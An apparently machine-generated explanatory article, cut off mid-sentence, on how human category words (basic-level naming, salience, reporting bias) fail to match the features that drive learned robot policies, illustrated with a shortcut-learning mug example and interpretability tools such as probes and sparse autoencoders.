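# Mismatch between human category vocabularies and the features that drive learned policies

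## What does it mean for human categories and a policy's features to mismatch?

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is a learned function that turns observations into actions. The observations may be video game pixels, a simulator's state or a real robot's camera images, and the actions may be button presses or arm movements. Engineers usually train a policy rather than write it by hand. They collect demonstrations of a task or define a reward for success, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network until its actions match the demonstrations or earn the reward. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

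People describe a policy's behavior in ordinary words, such as "the robot picks up the mug" or "the robot goes around the chair", and they use the same words when they want to change that behavior. But the policy computes its actions from whatever quantities proved useful in training, and the usual training procedure doesn't tie those quantities to the words. Psychologists have studied the categories people use, and interpretability researchers have studied what neural networks compute internally. Few studies examine both, so most claims about the gap between them are inferred from two separate literatures.

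A feature is a quantity that a policy computes from its input and represents internally, such as an estimate of the distance between gripper and table. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use the word both for an internal component of a model and for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Only the internal sense matters for correction, because a policy can only act on what it has represented.

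A human concept is a category, property or relation that a person can recognise and use in thought, with or without a word for it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) also requires that someone be able to communicate about it. The looser definition includes a cook's concept of ready dough, even if the cook cannot say how they recognise it. A category vocabulary contains only the concepts that a group of people readily names when describing scenes. For example, people can notice how far a mug's handle is from the table's edge, but few would mention that distance when describing the scene.

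### A red mug on the left

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with two mugs, one red and one blue, and is always told to fetch the red one. In every training scene, the red mug is somewhere in the left half of the table and the blue mug is somewhere in the right half. The exact spots vary, so the policy has to use its camera. After training, the arm succeeds every time, and observers say that it fetches the red mug.

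In fact, the robot reaches for whatever is on the left. The two accounts agree on every training scene, so an observer could watch thousands of them and have no reason to prefer either. They predict different behavior only when somebody moves the mugs. A third account, that the robot fetches the leftmost mug wherever it is, also fits all the training scenes.

| Scene | "It fetches the red mug" | "It fetches whatever is in the left half" | "It fetches the leftmost mug" |
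|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the left, blue on the right (all of training) | red | red | red |
| The same scene with the mugs swapped | red | blue | blue |
| Both mugs in the right half, blue further left | red | nothing | blue |

Swapping the mugs refutes the observers' account but doesn't settle which of the other two is right. The last scene distinguishes all three. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

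The observers' description, "It fetches the red mug", is true of every run they saw. But it doesn't correctly predict what the policy will do in new scenes, and it may not help anyone repair the policy.

Position here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but not in changed conditions. According to *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a policy can come to rely on factors that don't matter for the task (*v*) when they are not independent of the factors that do (*u*) in the training data, that is, when p(*u*, *v*) ≠ p(*u*)p(*v*). In the mug scenes the dependence is total, because a mug's colour determines its side. Shortcuts also occur in real robots. One that Xing and colleagues trained chose its task from the camera's viewpoint and disregarded the instruction.

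### Correlation and intervention

A feature is a driver if changing it alone changes the policy's action. Many features accompany an action without driving it. Joshi and colleagues sort the relevant evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three kinds of question: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence that answers one of these questions is not enough to answer the next.

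For the mug robot, being red and being on the left correlate equally well with which mug the arm reaches for. When we intervene by repainting the mugs where they stand, the arm still goes left. The counterfactual question is whether, in a particular failed run, the robot would have fetched the red mug if that mug had been on the other side. One practical way to approach this is to show the failed run beside a counterfactual demonstration, which is a run of the policy in the same scene with one thing changed.

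Moving a mug changes several things at once, though, including shadows, the angle of the handle and the distance to the gripper, so isolating the feature that drives the policy usually means looking inside the network. An older approach is the probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property off a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce on a given input. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this work built up a rich catalogue of the information present in activations between 2016 and 2019. But information can be present without the policy using it. The mug robot's network may well compute colour, perhaps because earlier training on photographs made colour useful. A probe could then recover "red mug on the left" almost perfectly, even if the arm would go left whatever the mug's colour.

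Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a newer tool for the same job. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, because a network represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates and so spreads each quantity over several of them. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + α_m*u*_m

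Here *b* is a constant, each *u* is a direction, each α is the strength of one feature, and almost all of the α are zero for any given input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, which pushes the SAE towards using few directions at a time. Training uses no human labels. Features are named afterwards, typically by a person who looks at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and writes down what they have in common.

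Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) stress in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that such a name shows only that the feature is on when the concept is true. To test whether the policy acts through the feature, they clamp it, holding it at a chosen value while the robot runs, and check whether the arm moves as expected from the name. They look inside the policy because, as with the mug, watching the robot isn't enough to explain a failure. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started closing too early.

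### Two overlapping sets

A common picture of the gap comes from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google. Kim's 2022 conference keynote, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), presented two partly overlapping circles, one for what humans can represent (H) and one for what machines can represent (M). Kim's example of something only in M is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it changed the course of the game.

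In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) described the circles as vocabularies together with the concepts they can express. Even two people from different cultures have circles that don't fully overlap. For example, the Korean word *jeong* names an affection that grows only with time, and explaining it requires describing a good deal of Korean culture. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, argue that interpretability research has mostly tried to force everything in M into the overlap, with limited success.

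Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reproduce the picture and add a warning that does more damage than the picture itself. Even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap, they expect, will turn out on inspection to differ between people and machines. They cite the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. The label is not a bad one. It also invites readers to assume that the unit matches their own notion of sentiment in cases nobody has checked. (Their proposed remedy is to coin new words for machine concepts.)

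Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that the gap will close by itself, since larger models share more and more concepts with people. They answer that tiny, meaningless changes to inputs still produce drastic errors, and that systems beyond human skill will widen the gap again. The mug example is another reason for doubt. Even if a larger network represented both "red" and "left" perfectly, the two would still be equally good guides in the training scenes, because increasing scale alone does not add a scene that separates them.

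The two-circle diagram can't show this problem because it records only which concepts people and the machine have. "Red" and "left" are both human concepts, and the robot's network may represent both, so the diagram shows no mismatch. But correction depends on two smaller sets: the features that drive the robot's behavior, which are only some of those it represents, and the category vocabulary, which covers only some of the concepts people can think of.

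### Four kinds of mismatch

Sometimes people have no concept for the feature that drives a policy. AlphaGo's Move 37 may be such a case. Freiesleben discusses evidence that image classifiers use texture patterns that predict an object's class but that people do not use. Freiesleben suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that there are probably many more useful concepts of this sort than human ones. Human concepts also change over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago.

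In the mug case, people have the relevant concept but do not mention it. Every observer would agree, if asked, that the mug was on the left, but they say "the red mug" because they would use colour and kind to pick it out for another person. Camera viewpoint is also easy to understand, but few people would mention it when describing a robot at a table. This mismatch looks like the easiest to repair, because a well-chosen question might be enough, but it is also easy to overlook, because the description people give sounds complete.

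An existing word can also be too broad or too narrow to describe the feature a policy uses. Hewitt and colleagues note that successful words are neither too specific nor too general. Nobody has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table, since it would almost never be useful, and a word like "thing" applies so widely that it conveys little. A policy's features don't have to be useful in conversation, so they need not match the level of detail of our words. Suppose a second robot responds to any red patch of roughly the right size. "Mug" is then too narrow, and the robot will also grab a red apple. If a third robot responds only to mugs whose handle faces the gripper, "mug" is too broad, and the robot's failures will look random to anyone who expects it to respond to all mugs.

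In the remaining kind of mismatch, which is harder to see from outside, the word fits the feature's activity but not its effect on action. Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the output. A feature can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, the mug robot might have a feature that switches on exactly when the red mug is in view, which a researcher could reasonably name "red mug", but that has no influence on the arm.

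Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this split in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model. They gave each SAE feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate the feature match the words associated with its direction, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model produce those associated words. Few features scored high on both. One feature tied to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". Another feature made the model write fluently about hair but had an input score of zero, so someone naming it from the words that activated it would probably not have thought of hair.

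These scores come from language models and concern words, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that the same split is common in robot policies. Ahmed and colleagues found that clamping single features in a VLA moved the arm in the named way for twelve of fourteen motion concepts, so some names match the features' effects in robots too.

### When does a correction reach the driver?

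One response to this mismatch is to build the human vocabulary into the model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a model into a part *g*, which maps the input to a fixed list of human concepts, and a part *f*, which makes the decision from that list alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Their model for grading knee arthritis used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that entry and the model recomputes the grade. The correction changes only the model's estimate of the concept, and Koh and colleagues caution that it shows nothing about what causes arthritis. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built such lists into game-playing policies in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

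A bottleneck lets people name the feature that drives a policy's choice, but that feature can still be the wrong one. If the mug robot's list contains the colour and the side of each mug, *f* can still choose by side, though a person can now edit "left" to "right" and see the choice change. Leaving side off the list may not prevent this, because real lists are typically incomplete, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that models with incomplete lists can stay accurate only if extra information leaks past the listed concepts. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect a missing concept from the contradictions it creates among the known ones.

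Most policies have no bottleneck, and people correct them from outside. Human-guided correction means changing a policy using what a person says, marks, demonstrates or removes. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that this is difficult because a person's input depends on the person's representation of the task, while the robot's learning method treats it as though it depended on the robot's.

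Suppose the owner of the mug robot sees it bring the blue mug, decides that it is bad at colours, and records fifty more demonstrations of fetching the red one. If the red mug stands on the left in all fifty, the existing policy already gets them right, and training changes almost nothing. If the owner leaves the mugs where they were when the robot failed, every demonstration contradicts the leftward rule. The owner's diagnosis is equally mistaken in both cases, but only the second set of demonstrations gives training a reason to change the feature that drives the policy. The question is therefore when a correction made in everyday terms affects that feature.

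## Which categories do people use when they describe a scene?

Every object has many correct names, and a person making a correction in everyday terms has to choose one. The red mug is also a mug, a piece of crockery, a ceramic object and a thing. Brown (1958), in *How Shall a Thing Be Called?*, listened to adults naming objects for children and found that their choices were quite uniform and easy to predict from what he would have said himself.

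Brown proposed that the most common name for an object is at the "level of usual utility", meaning that it groups the object with the things people treat as interchangeable with it. Dimes share a name because any dime buys the same things as another. A family calls its dog Prince because they don't treat him as interchangeable with other dogs, while most neighbors have no need for that distinction and call him a dog. A preference for short, common words would explain why people say "dog" rather than "quadruped", but not why adults say "pineapple" when "fruit" is shorter and more frequent in print. Counting only the occasions on which people name pineapples would make the preference fit, but it would explain almost nothing, since the question is why people use "pineapple" on those occasions.

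Brown acknowledged having no counts to test this idea. But if it is right, the words in a correction reflect what people do with objects, which may differ from what a robot does with them.

### The experiments on the basic level

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, reported counts from twelve experiments, mainly on nine hierarchies of everyday objects. Each hierarchy had three levels: a broad superordinate category such as furniture, narrower categories such as chair and lamp, and subordinate categories such as kitchen chair. Rosch and colleagues argued that one level, which they called basic, is special because it is the broadest level at which the members of a category have a lot in common.

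In the first experiment, 200 students read names of objects and listed each object's attributes. Each student saw names from only one level, so nobody compared "chair" with "furniture". Twenty students saw each name, and the researchers kept an attribute if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. In the second experiment, students described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. A movement counted as shared only if at least four students described the same body part moving in the same way at the same point in the sequence.

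| Hierarchy | Shared attributes: superordinate / basic / subordinate | Shared movements: superordinate / basic / subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 / 7.0 / 7.8 | 1 / 11.7 / 12.3 |
| Clothing | 2 / 8.3 / 9.7 | 2 / 19.0 / 19.2 |
| Tools | 3 / 8.7 / 9.2 | 2 / 19.2 / 18.0 |
| Fruit | 3 / 8.3 / 9.5 | 4 / 21.3 / 20.5 |
| Musical instruments | 1 / 8.3 / 8.7 | 0 / 16.7 / 16.2 |
| Vehicles | 1 / 11.7 / 16.8 | 1 / 18.0 / 18.2 |

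Most of the increase in attributes comes between the superordinate and the basic level. People use different kinds of furniture in different ways, but they bend their knees and lower their weight onto nearly all chairs. Learning that a chair is a kitchen chair adds very little. Vehicles are a partial exception, because names like "sports car" added about five more attributes.

Both of these tasks depend on words, so Rosch and colleagues also compared shapes. They traced the outlines of 64 photographed objects, scaled them to the same size, laid pairs over each other and measured the ratio of shared to unshared area. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same basic category (such as two shirts) overlapped more than objects that shared only a superordinate category (a shirt and a shoe). Comparing objects within a single subordinate category raised the overlap much less. The researchers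 then averaged pairs of outlines and asked other students to identify the resulting shape. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students named it correctly 78% of the time. When the outlines came from different basic categories and neither object was recognisable in the blend, students did no better than chance at choosing even the superordinate category.

People also recognise basic categories fastest. Students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. When the name was correct, they took 535 milliseconds on average at the basic level ("chair"), 591 at the superordinate level ("furniture") and 659 at the subordinate level ("living room chair"). Subordinate names are often longer phrases, which might explain part of the extra time at that level.

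The result most relevant to correction comes from free naming, in which students leafed through a packet of colour pictures and wrote the name of each object. Of the 1,618 names that Rosch and colleagues tabulated, 1,595 were at the basic level, 14 were subordinate and one was superordinate. In a separate test, students made no errors with the superordinate names and, outside the biological categories, very few with the subordinate ones, so ignorance of those names doesn't explain the result. Word frequency doesn't explain it either, because the superordinate word was more common than the basic-level one in nine of fifteen comparisons.

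Some packets held one picture from each broad category, so "clothing" would have been enough to identify an item. Others held two kinds of guitar, so "guitar" was ambiguous. Students wrote basic names almost equally often in every condition (532, 533 and 530 times). But they weren't labelling the pictures for anyone in particular. The experiment doesn't measure how people describe things when they have a reason to be more specific, such as mentioning a mug's colour so that a robot brings the right one of two.

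The basic level can differ from the one a dictionary or a botanist would choose. Rosch and colleagues expected maples, trout and sparrows to be basic, but found that trees, fish and birds were. Students listed ten attributes for trees and only one more, on average, for maples, birches and oaks. The researchers suspected that city dwellers don't know what distinguishes a maple, which would make the basic level depend partly on expertise.

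People seem to need words for basic categories more than for superordinate or subordinate ones. According to four fluent signers, American Sign Language had regular signs for 90% of the basic categories outside biology, compared with 33% of the superordinate categories and 8% of the subordinate ones. When three-year-olds named nine pictures each, all but one of their 270 names were at the basic level, though some were wrong (they often called grapes blueberries).

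The attribute lists also give a sense of what a basic name conveys. Students wrote that chairs have legs, a seat and a back, and that you sit on them. All of this stays true when somebody moves the chair to another room. A chair's position in a scene can't appear on such a list, because chairs don't share one. Rosch and colleagues did not set out to study this, but the lists suggest that names for kinds of object leave out the sort of feature that drove the mug robot, which reached for whatever was on the left.

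### Why does a middle level win?

The psychologist Gregory Murphy discusses the common suggestion that basic categories are both informative and distinctive. A category is informative if you can infer a lot about an object's features from knowing that it belongs to the category, and distinctive if it differs from contrasting categories. "Kitchen chair" is informative, but kitchen chairs are hard to tell from other chairs. Furniture is easy to tell from fruit, but you can infer little about what an object looks like or how to use it from knowing that it is furniture.

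It is hard to quantify what makes a category basic. Rosch and colleagues proposed that basic categories have the highest cue validity, which is based on the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has some feature. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, repeat a standard objection that this probability can never be lower for a broader category, since any winged thing that is a bird is also an animal. Rosch and colleagues recognised this problem and replied in a footnote that they meant a psychological quantity rather than a true probability. The reverse probability, that of a feature given the category, tends to favour the narrowest category, because a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general. Multiplying the two probabilities usually doesn't single out the basic category either. When Corter and Gluck tried this on nine everyday basic categories,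 the product was highest for the superordinate category in seven cases.

*Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (Gluck and Corter, 1985) introduced a better measure, based on a guessing game. Suppose a player has to guess whether an object has a feature *f*, and knows only how common *f* is. Experiments on such games show that people tend to match probabilities. If 60% of objects have the feature, they guess "present" about 60% of the time, although always guessing "present" would be right more often. The guess is independent of the object, so the probability that the feature is present and the player says so is P(*f*) × P(*f*) = P(*f*)².

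Now suppose that someone tells the player whenever the object belongs to category *C*. The player then guesses *f* with probability P(*f*|*C*), and the probability of a correct guess becomes P(*f*|*C*)². The improvement occurs only when the object is in *C*, which happens with probability P(*C*). Adding up the expected improvement over all features gives the category's utility:

CU(*C*) = P(*C*) × Σ [P(*f*|*C*)² − P(*f*)²]

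Corter and Gluck illustrate this with newspapers. Suppose that a third of newspapers are tabloids, that 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover and that 60% of all newspapers do. The picture contributes 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²), or about 0.15. Black ink contributes nothing, even though every tabloid has it, because every other newspaper has it too.

To compare three levels, take a kitchen shelf with eight objects: two mugs, two plates, two knives and two spoons. Mugs and plates are crockery, and knives and spoons are cutlery. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the following features:

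- Each broad group has one feature of its own. Crockery is ceramic and cutlery is metal.
- Each of the four kinds has three features found on no other kind. Mugs, for example, are hollow, have a looped handle and hold hot drinks.
- Each object has one feature found on nothing else, such as the colour of the red mug.

That makes 22 features. The squares of their frequencies on the whole shelf add up to 1.375, which is the player's expected score without any category information.

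| Category | Share of objects | Expected score if told the category | Improvement | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crockery | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Mug | 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.125 | 0.78 |
| Red mug | 0.125 | 5 | 3.625 | 0.45 |

The score for "mug" consists of 1 for being ceramic, 3 for the features all mugs share, and 0.25 each for red and blue, since half the mugs are red and half are blue. "Red mug" allows slightly better guesses than "mug" but applies to half as many objects. "Crockery" applies to twice as many objects as "mug" but leaves most features uncertain.

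The middle level doesn't always have the highest utility. If each kind had only one feature of its own instead of three, "crockery" would have a higher utility than "mug", at 0.44 to 0.41. Utility also depends on the surroundings. On a shelf with nothing but the two mugs, "mug" would have a utility of zero, because the player would learn nothing new from it, and "red mug" would have a utility of 0.25. This fits the way people pick out one mug from two, but it fits less well with the naming experiment, where students kept writing "guitar" when the packet held two kinds of guitar. One possible explanation is that people carry over a name that is useful across the many settings in which they meet guitars, and adjust it only when a listener would otherwise be confused.

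### How well does category utility predict the basic level?

Corter and Gluck applied the formula to attribute lists from the Rosch study for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. For fruit, the average utility was 0.69 at the subordinate level, 1.13 at the basic level and 0 at the superordinate level. All nine basic categories scored higher than the categories above and below them. The comparison with the superordinate level means little, because that score is zero by construction. If the whole population consists of fruit, learning that something is a fruit adds no information.

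To make the comparison fairer, Corter and Gluck added to each population an imaginary contrasting category that shared none of its features. The basic category then scored highest in only five of nine cases: all three for furniture, two for musical instruments and none for fruit. When they assumed instead that fruit shared two of its features with the contrasting category, apple and peach scored highest again. So the prediction depends heavily on what else is in the population, and nobody knows what population a person has in mind when naming an apple.

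Experiments with invented objects avoid some of this uncertainty because the experimenter decides which features exist, and they remove the usual differences in how long people have known the words. In a 1982 experiment that Corter and Gluck reanalysed, Murphy and Smith taught people narrow, middle and broad names for sixteen drawings of fictitious tools. People verified the middle names fastest, at 678 milliseconds, compared with 723 for the narrow names and 879 for the broad ones. Category utility was also highest for the middle level, at 0.47. It was nearly the same for the other two levels (0.30 and 0.31), even though people were much slower with the broad names than with the narrow ones.

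In 1983 Hoffmann and Ziessler built three hierarchies, each designed to have a different basic level. People were fastest with the broadest categories in the first hierarchy, the middle ones in the second and the narrowest in the third. Category utility was highest at the level people were fastest with in the second and third hierarchies, and tied between the top and middle levels in the first. These results are the best evidence that the distribution of features can produce a basic level on its own, and that the middle level has no special status.

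The formula gives every feature the same weight, though people notice some features much more than others, and it leaves out correlations between features, to which people are sensitive. Corter and Gluck therefore warn against reading it as a theory of how people learn categories. The everyday tests also have a limit for robotics, because they used features that people had listed. The most useful categories could be quite different if the list contained a policy's features instead. A program can form categories this way if someone builds the measure into it. Fisher's 1987 program COBWEB, for example, groups objects to maximise average category utility, whereas ordinary policy training has no such term.

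### When do people use other levels?

Rosch and colleagues expected unusual objects to be exceptions. Someone may recognise a flamingo as a flamingo before recognising it as a bird, and a beanbag chair has so little in common with other chairs that it is almost a basic category of its own. *Pictures and Names* (Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn, 1984) and *Category Differentiation in Object Recognition* (Murphy and Brownell, 1985) later reported that, as expected, people identify typical members of a category fastest by the basic name but tend to identify atypical members faster by a more specific one. The explanation that people use informative and distinctive categories also fits this result, because a penguin is easier to tell from other birds than a kitchen chair is from other chairs, and "penguin" gives much more information than "bird" does.

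So a person correcting a robot may well say "the mug" for an ordinary mug and use a narrower name for an odd one, without meaning to change the rule. Viewing time also matters. When people see a picture very briefly, they can sometimes tell that it shows an animal before they can tell that it shows a dog, so the category they recognize first is not always the one they prefer to use when naming it.

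The near-unanimity in the naming experiment also depends on the task. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer, Gomez and Dumais (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose in five computer-related areas. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. They calculated that a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word for each thing would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

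These findings are compatible, because a picture of a single guitar has an obvious name, but an editing operation or a group of items for sale does not. People correcting a robot probably refer to both kinds of thing. Their word for a mug should be fairly predictable, but their words for what the arm did wrong with it may vary a great deal. None of these studies asked people to describe a robot's mistakes, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a fixed list of concepts, like the one in a concept bottleneck, needs several words for each entry even when everyone has the same concept in mind.

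### Do vision-language models name things as people do?

Vision-language models learn to describe images largely from text that people wrote, so they probably pick up at least some human naming habits. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D. They used 28,250 images, 50 from each of 565 categories in the Ecoset dataset, and prompted each model to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They checked whether the description contained the dataset's word for the category, which they treated as the basic-level word.

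Llama used the basic level in 60% of its descriptions and Molmo in 52%. A second prompt told the model to name the kind of expert who deals with the object, say that it was one, and describe the subject in that role. The rates fell to 54% and 49%. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level and move away from it under an expert prompt, as human experts do.

The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. Sawyer and colleagues use 50% as the lowest rate that would count as a human-like preference, on the grounds that the basic level is the one people use most. But the most popular of three levels needs only a little over a third of the total. The students in the Rosch study, meanwhile, used basic names more than 98% of the time. Both models are well above the first figure and far below the second, and 50% corresponds to neither. (The comparison with the students is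 rough, because they labelled pictures of single objects and the models described varied photographs.)

Word matching adds errors in both directions. "Kitchen chair" contains "chair", so a subordinate name can count as basic. A synonym can count as a miss, and so can a correct description of something else in the photograph. For example, Sawyer and colleagues cite an image labeled "banana" in the dataset that shows a child in front of what looks like a banana tree. Llama did not use the expected word in 12,870 of its expert-prompt descriptions. Sawyer and colleagues call these subordinate or superordinate, but word matching can't establish that. Some may have used a different basic-level word, and others may have been wrong.

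Descriptions had a limit of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the expert prompt made the model use some of them to name a profession and claim to belong to it. If the limit cut off a description before its main noun, the result would look like a move away from the basic level. Sawyer and colleagues mention that the prompt uses up tokens, but they don't report how often the limit cut off the main noun.

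Their test statistics are also too large for the counts they report. They used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the standard error expected from sampling alone. For Llama, the counts are 17,030 and 15,380 out of 28,250, which gives (0.603 − 0.544) / 0.0042, or about 14, but the reported value is 77. For Molmo, the counts give about 7, but the reported value is 17. The rates still differ by more than chance after both corrections, although the test assumes independent samples and the same images appear under both prompts.

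The error does matter in one comparison. Sawyer and colleagues report that Molmo, under the expert prompt, still used basic-level words significantly more often for biological than for non-biological objects (z = 9). With 50 images in each of the 204 biological and 361 non-biological categories, the counts give rates of 48.9% for biological objects and 49.4% for non-biological ones. This difference is tiny and in the opposite direction, with an absolute z below 1.

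Even a much better study of this kind would be evidence only about the words people use. Training a vision-language model to predict human descriptions directly rewards it for producing "chair" when shown a kitchen chair, whereas representing "chair" helps a robot policy only as far as it improves the robot's movements. Many VLAs start from a pretrained vision-language model, so they probably inherit a good deal of information about human categories, but they need not use it to control the arm, just as the mug robot need not use colour.

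If the mug robot also wrote captions, it could correctly write "a red mug and a blue mug" after somebody swapped the mugs, and still fetch the blue one. Neither Llama nor Molmo controlled a robot in the experiment, so their descriptions are no evidence of which features would drive a robot's actions.

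## How do salience and expertise change what people name?

The students in the naming experiments of Rosch and colleagues looked at one object at a time, so their answers show what people call a thing once they have decided to mention it. A robot's camera captures dozens of things at once, each with a colour, a position and a relation to everything around it. Anyone who describes the scene leaves out nearly all of this. What they include depends partly on salience (how strongly something draws attention or prompts mention) and partly on what they have learned to look for.

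### Which objects get a mention?

Spain and Perona (2008), in *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, asked people to list what they saw in 97 photographs by Stephen Shore. Twenty-five people looked at each photograph, and each named ten objects. Two people's lists for the same photograph tended to share only about two-thirds of their objects, and the order varied a great deal. Together the viewers named dozens of objects per photograph, most of which only a few people mentioned.

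Spain and Perona defined an object's importance as the probability that a viewer names it first. Counting first words would be a wasteful way to measure this, because many objects have an importance below 1% and it would take hundreds of viewers to see the differences. So they treated naming as drawing balls of different sizes from an urn without putting any back. If π is the importance of each object, then

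P(a viewer names object *i* next) = π_*i* / (1 − total importance of the objects already named)

Suppose a photograph contains only a mug, a table and a window, with importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Someone who names two objects will list the mug and then the table with probability 0.5 × 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Fitting the model means finding the importances that make everybody's lists most probable, so the fit depends on the order of each whole list.

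The model fitted many photographs well but failed on many that had an obvious central object. In these, 10 to 30% of viewers never mentioned the central object, while the others named it early. In the simple model, a list with the table and then the window has a probability of only 0.3 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.09, so a few such lists lower the estimate for the mug. Spain and Perona suspected that some viewers found the main object so obvious that they moved on without writing it down. They therefore also subtracted the importance of the most important unlisted object from the denominator. The list without the mug then has a probability of 0.3/0.5 × 0.2/0.2 = 0.6, and the estimate for the mug can stay high.

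They also looked for measurements that predict importance. They outlined the objects by hand and used a regression to choose among 30 properties of each outline. The first property selected was distance from the centre of the picture, followed by closeness to the points that divide the picture into thirds, which photographers use as a rule of composition. A computed measure of how visually conspicuous the object was came fourth. Naming objects in the predicted order captured more of the measured importance than naming them in order of conspicuousness alone, but less than people's own lists did. One fire hydrant mattered much more to viewers than the regression predicted, perhaps because the regression used no information about the kind of object.

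*Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (Berg, Berg and colleagues, 2012) examined the size and location of objects, the category of the object and scene, and how unusual it was for an object to have a certain attribute or appear in a certain scene. People describing the images favoured large and central objects, and favoured people over most other things. Because Berg and colleagues treated what people describe as a proxy for what they find important, the study can't identify things that people care about but leave out.

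An object's position in the picture may be a poor guide to whether people will mention it when they talk about a robot. Photographers put what interests them near the middle, and Spain and Perona warn that their findings may not hold for haphazardly captured photographs. Images from a camera bolted above a workbench are more like those haphazard photographs, since the middle of the view may be bare table. The effect of size probably transfers better to robot cameras. If so, people are least likely to mention small things near the edge of the scene, and nothing in ordinary policy training prevents a policy from relying on them.

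### Why do people leave out what they expect?

People mention that a scooter is yellow but not that a banana is, because everybody already expects bananas to be yellow. Size and position don't explain this example, which comes from *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015).

The same omission distorts written text. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use "reporting bias" for the discrepancy between how common something is and how often people write about it. Their program for extracting general knowledge from text found 934,721 times that a person may have eyes, but only 1,568 times that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time".

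Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of crashes in that text with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. Dividing one by the other gives a rough rate of mention:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

(The text also covers crashes from other years and countries, so only the large differences between rows mean much.)

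Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two pressures on speakers. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as necessary and no more. Listeners assume that a man has two legs, so people mention the number only when he has one. The other pressure is to be interesting, and it can override the first. People report the homes that a forest fire destroyed even when the losses are no surprise, and they don't report a scratch on someone's left arm, however unusual it is. Some knowledge, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach, hardly ever appears in text because everyone learns it by moving around in the world.

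Robots depend heavily on that last kind of knowledge. A person correcting a grasp will probably not mention that the mug stayed still while the arm approached, although a policy might well depend on it.

Misra and colleagues measured how often people leave objects out of photo captions. They used MS COCO, a dataset that has both captions written by people and separate labels for the objects in each photo, and compared the two for 73 kinds of object. Captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized.

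A classifier trained on such captions learns to predict what people would write, which is different from what is in the picture. Misra and colleagues separated the two by giving each word two estimates. One, *v*, is the probability that the concept is visually present (*z* = 1) or absent (*z* = 0) in the image *I*. The other, *r*, is the probability that a person mentions it (*y* = 1), given its presence or absence. The prediction of what a person would write combines them:

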